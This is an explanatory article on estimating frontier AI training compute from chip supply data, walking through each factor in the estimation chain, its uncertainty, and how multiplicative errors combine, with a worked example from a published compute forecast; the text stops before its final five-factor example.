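# Uncertainty and correlation when estimating AI training runs from chip supply

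## How is the size of a training run estimated from chip sales?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Analysts count these operations in FLOP (floating-point operations) and write large totals in the form 4e27, which means a 4 followed by 27 zeros. Compute is one of the main inputs to AI progress, and regulators use it as a measure. The European Union's AI Act, for example, singles out models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP. The companies that build the largest models seldom publish their training compute.

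Outsiders can use chip makers' reported revenue to work out roughly how many AI chips exist. They then estimate what fraction of those chips one developer uses, what fraction of the developer's chips work on a single training run, how fast those chips compute, and for how long. Multiplying the number of chips by these estimates gives the size of the run. Each number has some error, the errors multiply too, and they may not be independent. Most of the difficulty is in working out the size of the combined error.

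### Why outsiders have to estimate

The size of a training run is easier to estimate when the developer publishes details about it. *Estimation*, a methods page from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public databases of AI models and chips, describes the main approaches. If the developer has published the size of the model and the amount of training data, an analyst multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of training examples, the number of passes over them, and six. If it has published the hardware used instead, the analyst multiplies chip-time by the chip's rated speed and the fraction of that speed the run achieved. For the image model iGPT-L, the developer reported about 2,500 V100-days, equivalent to one Nvidia V100 chip running for 2,500 days. At a rated speed of 125e12 operations a second, and assuming the run achieved 30%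 of it, that comes to 8.1e21 FLOP.

For many leading models, neither kind of detail is public. A third method is to fit a curve of benchmark score against training compute for models whose compute is public, then read the missing value off the curve. Epoch AI used this method for part of a list of 33 models above 1e25 FLOP. Epoch found that the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average for models with known compute. It does not apply the method to reasoning models, which use extra computation on a problem before they answer and so may score higher than their training compute would predict. Eight of the 33 models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3, have no compute estimate.

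Very little public information is available for estimating the training compute of 2026's closed models. Epoch AI's list stops around the middle of 2025, and its largest figure is 4.6e26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok-3. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* gives a chip count for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026. Huang, the head of Nvidia, spoke of roughly 100,000 or more, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman called it the company's first run on more than 100,000. A compute estimate also requires the length of the run, which the chip count doesn't provide. In the discussion of *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant guesses from the memory of the likely servers that Anthropic's Mythos might have 10 trillion parameters, but estimating compute from a parameter count also requires the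 amount of training data. OpenAI has also released a measure of how well its base models predict text, which the blogger Zvi welcomes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. This measure tracks what the training achieved but doesn't determine the compute used, because a more efficient method can achieve the same result with fewer operations.

Microsoft has disclosed more. It trained MAI-Base-1 on 8,192 Nvidia GB200 chips, according to Lockwood's *MAI-1*, which draws on the company's technical report.

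### The chain from chips to a run

When a developer is silent, the estimate takes this form:

training compute (FLOP) = chips sold (H100e) × operational share × developer share × run share × rated speed × utilization × duration in seconds

*Chips sold* means all the chips customers have received up to a given date, not just one year's sales. AI chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same rated computing speed. The H100 was the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and a GB200 counts as 2.53 H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases its estimates on company revenue, chip prices and industry analysts' reports. It doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired, but this matters little while the stock is growing fast. The world total had passed 15 million H100e by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI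 compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Any such total needs a date, because the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

A chip that a customer has received may still be in storage or awaiting installation. The *operational share* is the fraction of chips sold that are running. It depends on the deployment lag, which is the time between the recorded sale of a chip and its entry into service. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes a lag of between half a quarter and two quarters. The chips running today are roughly those that customers had bought one lag ago, so the same lag reduces the operational share more in a fast-growing fleet than in a slow-growing one. Google's fleet grew from 1.36 million to 4.98 million H100e during 2025. If it had grown at a constant percentage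 rate, the stock one quarter before the end of the year would have been 72% of the final stock. Epoch AI's median estimate of Google's operational share is 69%.

The *developer share* is the fraction of the world's operating AI chips that one developer uses, whether it owns or rents them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's share was about 10% to 15% at the end of 2025.

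Developers use most of their chips to serve users and run experiments. The *run share* is the fraction used for a single training run. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between serving users and R&D, and in 2024 it used most of its R&D compute for experiments rather than final training runs. If the 2024 pattern held in 2025, final runs used less than a quarter of OpenAI's compute. A larger research budget also doesn't always mean a larger training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* reports that OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, but GPT-5's training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's.

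A chip's *rated speed* is the manufacturer's maximum. No large run reaches it, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. *Utilization* is the number of useful training operations a run performs, as a fraction of the number it would perform at rated speed. Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% as typical for large runs. Utilization is easy to confuse with *goodput*, the fraction of time in which a run makes progress. Microsoft reports 90% goodput for MAI-Base-1, but a cluster with that goodput can still be computing at a third of its rated speed.

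Finally, *duration* is how long the run lasts. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so three months is not a safe default.

An analyst who knows a later link in the chain can skip the earlier ones. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of its computing fleet, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converts that into chips using the power each type draws, without estimating OpenAI's share of world supply. For GPT-6 Astra, the public count of 100,000 chips replaces four factors. If those chips were GB200-class, they amount to 253,000 H100e. At 1e15 operations a second per H100e and 30% utilization, they would perform about 2e26 FLOP a month. Three months of training would give 6e26 FLOP and six months 1.2e27, but the length of the run is not public.

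Estimates like these have a *median*, which the true value is equally likely to be above or below, and a *90% interval*, which runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile and is meant to contain the true value with probability 90%. Epoch AI's median for Anthropic's chips at the end of 2025 is 1.19 million H100e, with a 90% interval from 842,000 to 1.72 million. The *error factor* is the number k for which the interval runs from the median divided by k to the median times k. Here it is about 1.4, since the lower end is the median divided by 1.41 and the upper end is the median times 1.44. Ratios suit the chain better than plus-or-minus figures because its inputs are multiplied together, so an input that is double or half its true value puts the result off by a factor of two either way.

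Real intervals are often lopsided. The interval for OpenAI runs from 1.25 million to 2.19 million around a median of 1.74 million, so its lower end is further from the median in ratio terms. In such cases, the square root of the ratio of the upper end to the lower end serves as an average error factor, which is 1.32 here.

### A worked example: Agent-1

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) uses the same kind of multiplication to estimate future training runs. It supplements AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress in which a fictional leading company trains a series of models called Agent-0 to Agent-4. Agent-1 trains from July 2025 to February 2026. Its row in the forecast lists the world's supply of chips, the company's share of that supply, the share of the company's chips used for training, and the resulting compute. The document gives chip speed and utilization elsewhere,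 and the duration can be calculated from the training dates.

| Factor | Value for Agent-1 | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | 18 million H100e | 18 million H100e |
| Operational share | no such factor (in effect 100%) | 18 million H100e |
| Developer share | 9% | 1.62 million H100e |
| Run share | 40% | 648,000 H100e |
| Rated speed | 1e15 operations a second | 6.5e20 a second |
| Utilization | 30% | 1.9e20 a second |
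| Duration | about 8 months (21 million seconds) | 4.1e27 FLOP |

The reconstruction matches Dean's published figure of 4e27. It depends on 30% utilization, the value in the forecast's table of compute usage. The caption to a chart of the leading company's computing power assumes 40%, which would put Agent-1 at 5.5e27, a third more. A footnote gives 35% for pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of data) and 20% for post-training (the later refinement). The forecast splits training evenly between the two in 2025, so the average is 27.5%, which gives 3.7e27. That also rounds to 4e27, and perhaps the 30% began as a rounded average of this kind. A difference of a third is small next to other possible errors in the chain, but the chart and the table of training runs aren't directly comparable because they assume different utilization rates.

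Later estimates support the upper half of the table. Epoch AI now estimates that Nvidia alone had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025 and that Google had 3.7 million in chips of its own design. Together that is nearly 17 million, without counting chips from Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The table's 1.62 million H100e for the leading developer is also close to Epoch AI's estimate of 1.74 million for OpenAI.

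An analyst can count either all available chips or only those in operation, as long as the company's share is measured against the same chips. The estimate of 4.1e27 uses the company's 9% share of all 18 million available chips, which is 1.62 million. If 69% of the 18 million were running, the same 1.62 million would be 13% of the chips in operation, and the estimate would still be 4.1e27. Applying the 69% but keeping the 9% share would wrongly cut it to 2.8e27.

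The 40% figure is the weakest assumption in the estimate. It covers all of the company's training, including both pretraining and post-training, but the forecast assigns all of it to one model. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used less than a quarter of its fleet for final training runs in 2024. If that is a better guide, the estimate of Agent-1's training compute falls to less than 2.6e27 FLOP.

The share of the fleet used for training also depends on the period it is measured over. For 2024, Dean puts OpenAI's training at 40% of an average fleet of 250,000 H100e, and calls this consistent with 100,000 chips pretraining for four months and 100,000 doing post-training for two and a half. Each run uses 40% of the fleet while it is under way, but over the whole year the two together use 650,000 of 3 million chip-months, or 22%. The estimate needs the share during the run and the run's actual length.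 Multiplying an annual average share by a few months, or a peak share by twelve months, gives the wrong compute for the run.

### Two traps in the units

The first possible mistake concerns numerical precision. A chip can calculate with numbers stored in 16 bits or with less precise numbers stored in 8, and it typically handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast. Epoch AI defines H100e by 8-bit speed, which for the H100 is rated at 1.979e15 operations a second. Dean defines it by total processing performance, which is speed multiplied by the number of bits, and then counts 16-bit operations at 1e15 a second. The two definitions mostly give the same number of H100e for a given set of chips, because doubling the speed while halving the bits leaves the product unchanged. Under both, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips counts as about 2.5 H100s.

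The 16-bit and 8-bit conventions give different totals when chips are converted into operations. Multiplying Agent-1's 648,000 H100e by the 8-bit speed while leaving utilization at 30% gives 8.1e27 FLOP, twice the forecast's figure for the same chips over the same months. Dean gives both figures for the frontier run of early 2027, 2e28 FLOP or 4e28 at 8-bit precision. Either figure works if the precision is stated. Utilization also needs a stated precision, since 30% of the 16-bit maximum is 15% of the 8-bit maximum.

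Always using 16-bit speed does not solve the problem either. Epoch AI believes that major developers now widely train with 8-bit numbers, and a run that does so at the same utilization performs about twice as many operations. Epoch AI's model database records operations without adjusting for the number format. An analyst comparing a chain estimate with a database entry must therefore know, or guess, which format the developer used.

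The other mistake is to confuse the chips a company owns with those it rents or uses. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they depend on, so a list of chip owners would greatly understate their computing power. Google owned 4.98 million H100e at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate. Of these, 3.42 million were running and 1.58 million served Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory. An estimate that assumed DeepMind used all of Google's chips would therefore overstate the size of its training runs about threefold. Anthropic also uses some of Google's chips, so adding the chips Google owns to those Anthropic uses would count some of them twice.

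A company can also rent more capacity than it uses. Meta signed several large cloud contracts in 2025, and Epoch AI gives a 25% chance that none of that capacity was active by the end of the year. A company's total also depends on what counts as use. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own cloud for its own customers, and counting those chips could add up to roughly 25% to OpenAI's total. Epoch AI leaves them out, but it includes the equivalent chips for Anthropic, which pays for them.

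## How uncertain is each factor in the chain?

Some factors in the chain are based on company accounts and others mostly on an analyst's judgment, and the published intervals don't always show the difference. Epoch AI produces its intervals by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for every uncertain input, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. The interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the results. Analysts choose the input ranges, so an interval is only as reliable as the evidence behind those ranges.

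A second measure of error is the *log standard deviation*, which is the natural logarithm of the error factor, divided by 1.645. An error factor of 1.5, for example, corresponds to a log standard deviation of 0.25. The measure assumes that the factor is *lognormal*, meaning that its logarithm follows a normal distribution, in which 90% of values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle. Some sources give the 10th and 90th percentiles instead of the 5th and 95th. Those lie only 1.282 standard deviations from the middle, so the range must be widened before it can serve as a 90% interval.

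### Chips sold

Nvidia chips provide most of the world's AI computing power. Nvidia rarely publishes how many it has sold, but it reports its revenue from computing products every quarter. Epoch AI estimates the number sold by splitting that revenue between chip models, using what Nvidia tells investors about its sales, and dividing each part by an estimated price.

In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, this revenue was $102.3 billion. If 80% of it came from the H100 and its successor, the H200, which make up most of Nvidia's Hopper generation, then at an average price of $28,200 Nvidia sold 2.9 million of these chips. Epoch AI's price range for 2024 is $25,000 to $32,000, which gives between 2.6 and 3.3 million chips, an error factor of 1.13.

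Price is the weak input here because Nvidia negotiates it privately. In 2024, analysts quoted by CNBC put the H100 at $25,000 to $40,000, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put it at $20,000 to $23,000. Nvidia also sells some chips inside complete servers, so part of the revenue comes from other components. For the later Blackwell generation, Epoch AI widened a starting range of $35,000 to $40,000 per chip to $33,000 to $42,000, a step it calls somewhat unprincipled.

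One Nvidia disclosure allows a check on Epoch AI's model. CEO Jensen Huang said that by October 2025 Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, so it is 8% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell. The two errors partly offset each other. If a Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100e, the model's total is 10.7 million H100e and Nvidia's is 11.5 million, a difference of 7%.

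The Hopper part of this check is weaker than it looks. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a bug in its code, which had used higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended and so counted too few chips. Correcting the bug pushed the estimate of H100 and H200 shipments above the number Nvidia had disclosed. Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions slightly, which brought the total back almost to where it had started. This was sensible, since a disclosed count is better evidence than a reported price, but it means Epoch AI chose its Hopper prices partly to fit Nvidia's count. The agreement between the two is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would do without a disclosure, and the 15% error for Blackwell is probably a better guide.

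The revenue figures also leave the Hopper price uncertain. Huang said 4 million chips brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI estimates that about $126 billion of Nvidia's revenue came from the same chips. That would mean 5 million chips at $25,000 each, or 4.2 million at $30,000. Both of Huang's numbers are round, which may explain part of the gap.

Chips that companies design for their own use are harder to count. Google buys its TPUs (tensor processing units) through the chip company Broadcom. Epoch AI estimates how much of Broadcom's AI revenue comes from Google, then estimates the price of a TPU from its production cost and Broadcom's profit margin. At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. If the margin could be anything from 50% to 65%, the price could be $2,000 to $2,860. The mix of TPU models adds more error, because a newer TPU can do several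 times the work of an older one. When Epoch AI revised its assumptions about the mix and the margins in January 2026, its count of TPUs rose by 5%, but its estimate of their total computing power rose by 36%. Its current interval for Google's TPUs has an error factor of 1.21, which is smaller than the factor of 1.36 by which that revision raised computing power.

Epoch AI's largest known error was in its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. It first estimated 2.5 million, mainly from satellite images of Amazon's data centers and analysts' guesses about what fraction of the chips those sites held. Amazon then disclosed about 1.4 million, so the first estimate was about 1.8 times the disclosed figure. The error had little effect on the world total, because the 1.1 million overcounted chips amount to about 700,000 H100e, under 4% of the roughly 20 million sold by the end of 2025.

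Most of Epoch AI's published intervals for chip sales extend by a factor of about 1.5 on either side of the median, so an error factor of 1.5 suits a single type of chip. The world total should be less uncertain, because overestimates of some chips offset underestimates of others and because Nvidia's disclosure covers more than half of the total. Epoch AI's interval for all the chips Google owns, 4.25 to 5.85 million H100e, has an error factor of 1.17. The world total also omits some manufacturers, which Epoch AI thinks account for less than 10% of the world's stock. An error factor of about 1.2 for total chips sold allows for all of this.

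### Operational share

Nvidia records a sale when it delivers a chip, often to a company that assembles servers. That company passes the server on to a cloud provider, which still has to install it. Epoch AI estimates the whole deployment lag at 0.5 to 2 quarters, with a median of about one, and acknowledges that detailed evidence is lacking.

The main evidence comes from CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. It told investors in 2025 that installation took about three months. Later that year it got more than 50,000 chips running within weeks of gaining access to the data centers. In its model of CoreWeave, Epoch AI therefore uses a lag of one quarter for the first half of 2025, 0.8 quarters for the third quarter and 0.4 for the fourth. Epoch AI partly inferred the last figure from cost, because CoreWeave added 260 megawatts of capacity in that quarter, and buying the chips a full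 quarter early would have left billions of dollars of equipment idle.

Converting a lag into the share of chips in operation requires the fleet's growth rate. At Google's average growth rate for 2025, a lag of half a quarter leaves 85% of the chips running, one quarter leaves 72%, and two quarters leave 52%. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Google at the end of 2025 is similar, at 55% to 87%, which is an error factor of 1.26. For Meta, whose fleet grew more slowly, the interval is 62% to 90% and the error factor is 1.21. The lag is uncertain by a factor of two either way, but with a lag of a few months, the share is that uncertain only if the fleet grows much faster than Google's.

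Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million (80%) of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide were running at the end of 2025 if the lag was one quarter, and about 12 million (60%) if it was two. CoreWeave's experience suggests that the higher figures are more likely for late 2025, if other companies sped up as well. A lag of 0.4 quarters would put Google's operational share at 88%, just above the top of Epoch AI's interval. But CoreWeave may well be faster than average, because its whole business is getting rented chips into service.

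The calculation also assumes that every chip waits equally long. Epoch AI gives an extreme example in which two-thirds of chips sit in storage for a year and the other third go into service at once. If the stock triples each year, 56% of all chips are running. A uniform lag of one year would give 33%, and a uniform lag of eight months, the true average, would give 48%. When the stock is growing and waiting times vary, using the average lag therefore underestimates the share of chips that are running.

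Technical problems can instead lower the fraction of sold chips that are in use. Overheating server racks delayed many installations of Nvidia's GB200 chip in early 2025, so that fraction was unusually small for the chips sold by then. An interval based on normal installation times doesn't cover such delays.

Counting the chips in data centers avoids the lag. Epoch AI estimates in *AI data centers* that its tracker covered 44% of global AI computing power, at 86 sites, in September 2026. But the estimate for a single site is less certain than the operational share. Epoch AI generally gives single-site estimates an 80% interval of a factor of 1.5 either way, which is equivalent to a 90% interval of a factor of about 1.7.

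### Developer share

The quality of the evidence on a developer's share depends on what the developer or its parent company has disclosed. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, gets most of its computing power from two data centers in Memphis whose chip counts are well documented, so its estimate has an error factor below 1.2. OpenAI has disclosed its electrical power, and its estimate has an error factor of 1.32. The published range for OpenAI's share of the world's operating chips, 10% to 15%, mostly reflects the deployment lag. OpenAI's total of about 1.7 million H100e is 11% of the world total if that total is 16 million, and 14% if it is 12 million.

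Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) are much harder to estimate, because each is a division of a company that also uses AI chips for many other purposes. The analyst has to work out how many chips the parent company has and then how many of them the laboratory uses.

The parent company's fleet is fairly well known. Google's TPUs all belong to Google. For Nvidia chips, Epoch AI starts from analysts' estimates of each large customer's purchases and adjusts them to fit Nvidia's statements that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data center revenue. It also checks the estimates against the customers' capital spending. Meta's share was about 11% in 2024, and Epoch AI raised it to about 13% for 2025 because keeping it at 11% would have meant that Nvidia chips made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending in a year of heavy AI investment, which it found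 unlikely. Adjustments of this size are small compared with the uncertainty in the second step.

To estimate DeepMind's share of Google's operating chips, Epoch AI splits them into a cloud half and an internal half, because Google's chief financial officer said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute served the cloud business in 2025. Some of the cloud half counts as DeepMind's because it runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers. Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's share of the cloud half at 35%, with a 90% interval of 20% to 60%, and its share of the internal half at 57%, with a 90% interval of 40% to 80%. Averaging the two gives 46%, with a 90% interval of 32% to 67%, an error factor of 1.45.

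Only the 50–50 split comes from Google. The cloud estimate is based on a comparison with competitors. Google's cloud business had about 2 million H100e. Anthropic sold more AI to businesses than Google did and probably used under 1 million H100e to serve all its users, so Gemini's business customers probably needed less than half of Google's cloud chips.

For the internal half, Epoch AI looks at a line in the accounts of Alphabet, Google's parent company, that consists mainly of shared AI research. That line was $16.76 billion in 2025, almost 90% of OpenAI's total R&D spending. OpenAI probably had close to 1 million H100e working on R&D, and a similar number at DeepMind would be about half of Google's chips outside the cloud business. But the line also includes salaries and data, and Google pays much less for computing power than OpenAI does, so the spending is only a rough guide to the number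 of chips.

SemiAnalysis estimates more directly that about 40% of Google's computing power goes to DeepMind's training. This is hard to reconcile with Google's own statement that its cloud business takes half, because only 10% would be left for Google's consumer chatbot, search, advertising and everything else. One of the two figures must be wrong or measure something different, and Google hasn't specified whether its "half" refers to chips, electrical power or money.

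Meta has disclosed even less. Its main alternative use for AI chips is recommendation systems, which choose the posts and advertisements that people see on Facebook and Instagram. Early in 2025, Meta said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, which includes these systems. The laboratory could still receive most of the AI spending, because capital spending also covers things that have nothing to do with AI. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of capital spending goes to AI and 51% to the core business. If all the non-AI spending falls within the core business, recommendation systems could account for only 21% of the total, leaving 70% of the AI spending for other AI work.

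Some analysts estimated on a podcast in mid-2025 that Meta used 50% to 60% of its chips for recommendations, and SemiAnalysis assigns about half of the chips Meta added that year to MSL. Epoch AI settled on a median of 51% and a 90% interval of 33% to 80%, an error factor of 1.56, and describes the range as "vibe-sy". Its 2024 ranges are wider, at 25% to 80% for Meta's AI division and 25% to 75% for DeepMind. Epoch AI calls the DeepMind range a fairly unprincipled guess.

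These intervals summarize what informed people believe, but nobody has been able to test them. Nvidia's disclosure showed that the Blackwell count was 15% too low, whereas neither Google nor Meta has published anything comparable about its laboratory. More data also wouldn't fully solve the problem of definition, because a research group that works on both chatbots and advertising doesn't belong cleanly to either side.

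### Run share

Most of the evidence on the run share concerns developers' annual spending rather than how many chips one run uses while it is under way. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on *inference* (running finished models for users). *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the final training runs of released models at 9.6% of the R&D part, or about 7% of OpenAI's whole compute budget. The rest of the R&D money went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

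Denain and Wu also looked at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong. Final runs made up 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The cost of the runs is still an estimate. One video model, Hailuo 02, may have cost MiniMax anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without video models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That is an error factor of 1.9, even though the company disclosed its total R&D compute spending. Shares of spending are also an imperfect guide to shares of operations performed, because chips used for experiments are idle more often than chips in a final run.

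A run's share of annual spending also understates its share of the fleet while it trains. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, probably between May and September 2024. OpenAI's fleet grew from about 103,000 to 386,000 H100e that year and would have been around 200,000 in the middle of the run. GPT-4.5 therefore used roughly 20% to 50% of the fleet while it trained, whereas all of OpenAI's final runs together accounted for 7% of annual spending.

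Even when the size of a developer's largest cluster is known, its largest training run may use far fewer chips. In late 2024, Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s, which held roughly 15% of its AI computing power at the time, and said it would use them to train frontier models. The largest training run Meta disclosed in 2025, for the never-released Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 H100s. An analyst who assumed that Meta would train its largest model on the whole cluster would have overestimated the number of chips by a factor of three.

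Epoch AI guesses that Meta didn't share the cluster with the teams that build recommendation systems. Perhaps the remaining chips ran experiments or other models. Behemoth's run share was 13%, based on Epoch AI's estimate that Meta's AI division had 248,000 H100e at the end of 2024. It would have been 40% if the run had used the whole cluster.

The training run for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also appears to have used a small share of the company's fleet. If its chips were GB200-class, they amounted to 15% of the fleet at the end of 2025. If the run took place later, when the fleet was larger, the share was lower.

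The difference between GPT-4.5 and the later runs may be more than chance. Epoch AI found that training runs grew more slowly in 2025 while companies kept building data centers, which left more chips available relative to the size of a run. It expects training compute to return to its earlier trend. A run share taken from 2024 could therefore be too high for 2025 but about right for a year when a developer uses its spare capacity.

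With so few cases, any interval for the run share is a matter of judgment. A range of 10% to 50% would include Behemoth, GPT-6 Astra, the estimate for GPT-4.5, and the 40% that Dean assumed for Agent-1. Its geometric midpoint is 22%, and its error factor is 2.2.

### Utilization

Developers sometimes publish utilization, so some measurements of this factor exist. They usually report *model FLOPs utilization* (MFU), which counts only the operations that the model's training requires in principle, not those the software repeats to save memory. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) defines MFU relative to the chip's maximum speed for the number format in use. Manufacturers publish that speed, so it adds almost no error once an analyst has fixed the format.

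The most familiar measurement of utilization is Meta's 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1, which it trained on H100s in 2024. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) still uses that range to estimate training times, but more recent reports give lower values. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an average of about 21% and a peak of 31% for a model trained on A100s, Nvidia's chip before the H100. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for pretraining on the much newer B300.

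A change in model design could explain part of the fall. Many recent models use a *mixture of experts*, in which each piece of text passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, or experts. This reduces the number of operations, but the chips spend more time moving data. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports average utilization on H100s of 35.7% for models with one expert and 22.0% for models with 32. The models with 32 experts also needed 1.69 times as much chip time as otherwise matched models with one, mostly because their utilization was lower.

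These measurements don't show what a leading laboratory achieves. The mixture-of-experts study used about 5,900 H100-hours, equivalent to one chip running for eight months. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a run has good reason to tune its software carefully, but it also has more chips to coordinate. The measurements still suggest that Epoch AI's typical range of 30% to 50% is too optimistic as a default for every recent run.

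Measured utilization also depends on the period a developer measures. Beam's was 21% in steady operation but 18% averaged over all training steps, including the slow ones after each restart. For EngGPT2, an analyst who used the peak instead of the average would overstate the training compute by almost half. The chain multiplies utilization by the full duration of the run, so it needs an average that includes slow periods and interruptions. Beam's 18% covers only executed steps, so counting any time when training stopped would lower it further.

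The measured values for large-scale pretraining range from 18% for Beam to 43% for Llama 3.1. Treating this range as a 90% interval gives an error factor of 1.55. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% (10th to 90th percentile) for models trained on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made for China. The corresponding 90% interval is 13% to 39%, with an error factor of 1.72.

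*Reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces answers and learns from their scores, needs a separate utilization figure because the model spends much of this phase generating text, which uses the chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu give a utilization of 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are 10% and about 3%. They don't explain the discrepancy, which could change the phase's estimated compute by a factor of three. For a model that spent much of its chip time on reinforcement learning, an interval based on pretraining would be too high and too narrow.

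### Duration

Duration would be easy to measure if developers announced when their runs began and ended. Some publish chip-hours instead, and then an analyst needs neither the number of chips nor the duration. The EngGPT2 report, for example, gives about 235,000 A100-hours for pretraining. For the largest closed models, neither the dates nor the chip-hours are usually available.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 trained for 90 to 165 days (10th to 90th percentile). The corresponding 90% interval is about 83 to 180 days, with a median of 122 days and an error factor of 1.48. This range is specific to that 2024 run, for which Epoch AI had evidence about when training started and stopped. If an analyst knows nothing about the dates, an interval of two to eight months is more realistic, with an error factor of 2. The eight-month upper end is the length of Agent-1's run in Dean's forecast.

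A model's release date is only weak evidence of when its training ended. GPT-4.5 probably finished training in September 2024, but OpenAI didn't release it until early 2025. Testing and post-training can fill the months before a release, and an outsider can't easily tell whether the main run was still going on during that time.

### Comparing the factors

| Factor | 90% interval | Error factor | Log standard deviation | Main basis |
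|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold, world total | median ÷ 1.2 to median × 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.11 | company revenue, checked against disclosures |
| Operational share, Google | 55% to 87% | 1.26 | 0.14 | installation times, mostly from one company |
| DeepMind's part of Google's chips | 32% to 67% | 1.45 | 0.22 | judgment, with one company statement |
| MSL's part of Meta's chips | 33% to 80% | 1.56 | 0.27 | judgment |
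| Run share | 10% to 50% | 2.2 | 0.49 | judgment from a few known runs |
| Rated speed, number format known | fixed | 1.0 | 0 | manufacturer's specification |
| Utilization, pretraining | 18% to 43% | 1.55 | 0.26 | published measurements |
| Duration, some evidence on dates | 83 to 180 days | 1.48 | 0.24 | estimate for GPT-4.5 |

The run share is the largest source of error, with a log standard deviation almost twice that of the next most uncertain factor. Even a narrower range of 15% to 40% would have an error factor of 1.63 and a log standard deviation of 0.30, still the largest in the table. Only duration comes close, and only when nothing is known about the run's dates, which raises its log standard deviation to 0.42.

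## What happens to the uncertainty when the factors are multiplied?

Suppose an estimate has only two uncertain factors, each with an error factor of 2. If their errors are independent, meaning that the error in one gives no information about the error in the other, the product has an error factor of 2.67. The product would be off by a factor of 4 if both factors were off by 2 in the same direction, since twice as many chips running for twice as long perform four times as many operations. But independent errors are seldom both that large in the same direction. The chance that both true values lie above their 90% intervals is 5% of 5%, or 1 in 400. Often one factor is too high while the other is too low, and the errors partly cancel.

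### Adding up the logarithms

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the logarithm of the training compute is a sum:

ln(compute) = ln(chips in operation) + ln(developer share) + ln(run share) + ln(rated speed) + ln(utilization) + ln(duration)

Here, chips in operation means chips sold multiplied by the operational share. When independent quantities are added, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add too. The squared log standard deviation of the product is therefore the sum of the squared log standard deviations of the factors. Both sides contain the same divisor, 1.645, which cancels, so an analyst can work with the error factors k directly:

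(ln k)² = (ln k₁)² + (ln k₂)² + (ln k₃)² + …

For two error factors of 2, ln 2 is 0.693 and its square is 0.480. The two squares add up to 0.961, and the square root of that is 0.980. The combined error factor is e to the power 0.980, or 2.67.

The rule also applies to division, because dividing by a quantity subtracts its logarithm, and subtracting an uncertain number increases the uncertainty as much as adding it would. So when revenue is divided by price to estimate chips sold, the errors in revenue and price combine in the same way.

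Risk analysts have used this method for decades. Slob (1994), in *Uncertainty Analysis in Multiplicative Models*, notes that it needs only a desk calculator when the uncertainties are lognormal. *Application of probabilistic methods to address variability and uncertainty in estimating risks* uses it to estimate safe exposure levels for the chemical PCE. One input has an error factor of 1.89, and another, for differences between people, has a factor of 4.3. Their combined error factor is about 4.9, so the smaller error adds little to the larger one.

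The squared log standard deviations of independent factors add up regardless of the shape of each factor's distribution. Only the conversion of the combined log standard deviation to a 90% interval assumes that the product is lognormal.

### An example with five factors

The medians in this example are round numbers close to the estimates for a leading developer at the end of 2025, and the error factors are illustrative. The error factor of 1.3 for chips in operation is close to the 1.34 we get by using the rule to combine the factors for chips sold (1.2) and the operational share (1.26). The 1.3 for utilization is optimistic, since published measurements suggest about 1.55. Rated speed is fixed at 1e15 operations a second, so it adds no uncertainty.

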